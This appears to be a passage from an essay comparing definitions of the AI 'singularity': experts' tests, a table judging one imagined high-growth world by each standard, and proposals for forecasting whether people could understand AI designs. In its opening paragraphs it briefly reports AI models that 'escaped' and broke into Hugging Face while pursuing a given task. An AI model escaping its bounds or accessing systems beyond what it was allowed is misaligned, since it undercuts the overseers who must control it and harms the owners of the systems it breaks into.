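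Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. In a singularity, he would expect people to lose control of AI, and the AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The escaped models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's criteria are a sensible test of danger, but they differ from Vinge's, under which a superhuman mind would bring about a singularity even if it obeyed people.

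In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter say a singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and exceeds human intelligence. They think today's AI does neither. A language model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Making a model smarter takes another round of training, which people have to start.

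Riemer and Peter credit Vinge with this definition, but he didn't require a machine to improve itself. He thought biologists might cause a singularity by enhancing people. Even Good's intelligence explosion needs only machines that design better machines, and they could do that without changing themselves. A definition based on self-modification alone can also be too easy to meet. Kahn describes a program from 2025 that rewrote its own code over 80 rounds and raised its score on a coding test from 20 to 50 percent. The program didn't change its underlying language model or anyone's daily life.

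The second half of their test has a different problem. They argue that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. If so, no machine could ever pass, however much it could do. A test of performance across many kinds of work would avoid this problem. By that standard, Altman was probably premature, since even in November the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed most of the freelance projects.

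People who agree on a test can still disagree about the result. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) reports that two South African experts accepted the same test but reached different verdicts.

### One world under different definitions

Suppose that the world economy grows by 10 percent a year, with a constant population. AI can do any job about as well as a typical professional, for slightly less money. It works at human speed, and each improvement in AI takes as long as the last. The same facts give different verdicts:

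| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom's machine intelligence | Yes | AI can do most professions as well as a typical person |
| AI Impacts' machine intelligence | No | AI would have to be better than people at every task |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | No | AI would have to beat the 90th-percentile professional |
| Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI | Yes | AI can do most jobs for no more than people cost |
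| A change as large as the Industrial Revolution | Not at first | A 33-fold rise in output per person takes about 37 years |
| Explosive growth | No | Growth is a third of the usual threshold |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | No | Output takes 7.3 years to double |
| Vinge's singularity | No | No mind is greater than human |
| Intelligence explosion | No | Improvements do not arrive sooner each time |
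| Jackson's test | Unknown | Growth doesn't reveal who sets AI's goals |
| Altman's gentle singularity | Probably yes | AI transforms work while life remains fairly familiar |

Small changes to the example can change which standards it meets. If the AI ran a hundred times faster than a person, it would be what Vinge called weakly superhuman, even if regulations and construction kept growth at 10 percent. If it became slightly better than people at everything, it would also meet the AI Impacts standard, and perhaps Vinge's, without any runaway process.

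The growth rate alone wouldn't make this world hard to understand. China's economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year for three decades after 1978, mostly with technology already in use elsewhere. Chinese families saw enormous changes, but economists could explain where the growth came from.

### Forecasting whether people will understand

None of the forecasts in the first table measures incomprehensibility. The economists' answers vary more under rapid progress, but this reflects difficulty in predicting the outcomes rather than in understanding them.

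Forecasters could measure a prediction horizon by scoring past predictions. In one common method, a forecaster who gives an event probability q scores (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong, and averages 0.16 if such events happen 80 percent of the time. If good forecasters once beat a simple guess on questions five years ahead, and later could do so only six months ahead, the horizon would have moved closer, provided their errors were hard to correct. Todd found that most people expected AI to progress too slowly, but they could correct a consistent error like that by expecting faster progress.

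A forecasting question about understanding would need to specify who has to understand what, how well, and by when. The Unique Games proof baffled an expert on its first night, but she could lecture on its main idea within a month. It would have counted as incomprehensible under a one-week deadline, but probably not under a two-month one. The question would also need to specify what help is allowed, because she studied the proof with an AI model.

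Forecasters could ask, for example, whether by 2032 an AI will have designed a machine that ten leading engineers cannot explain after a year of study. Judges could test the engineers by altering parts of the machine and asking them to predict the effects. A memorised explanation would help less on this test than on an ordinary exam. The engineers could take the test first without AI and then with it, to show how much they understood on their own.

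The judges would have to choose the machine by a rule fixed in advance. Otherwise, they could search for the most confusing one. They would also need to test the engineers on complicated machines designed by people, since the engineers might fail on those too. Even then, a failure after one year wouldn't prove that people could never understand the machine. Vinge's strong claim has no deadline, so a forecasting question can test only a weaker version of it.
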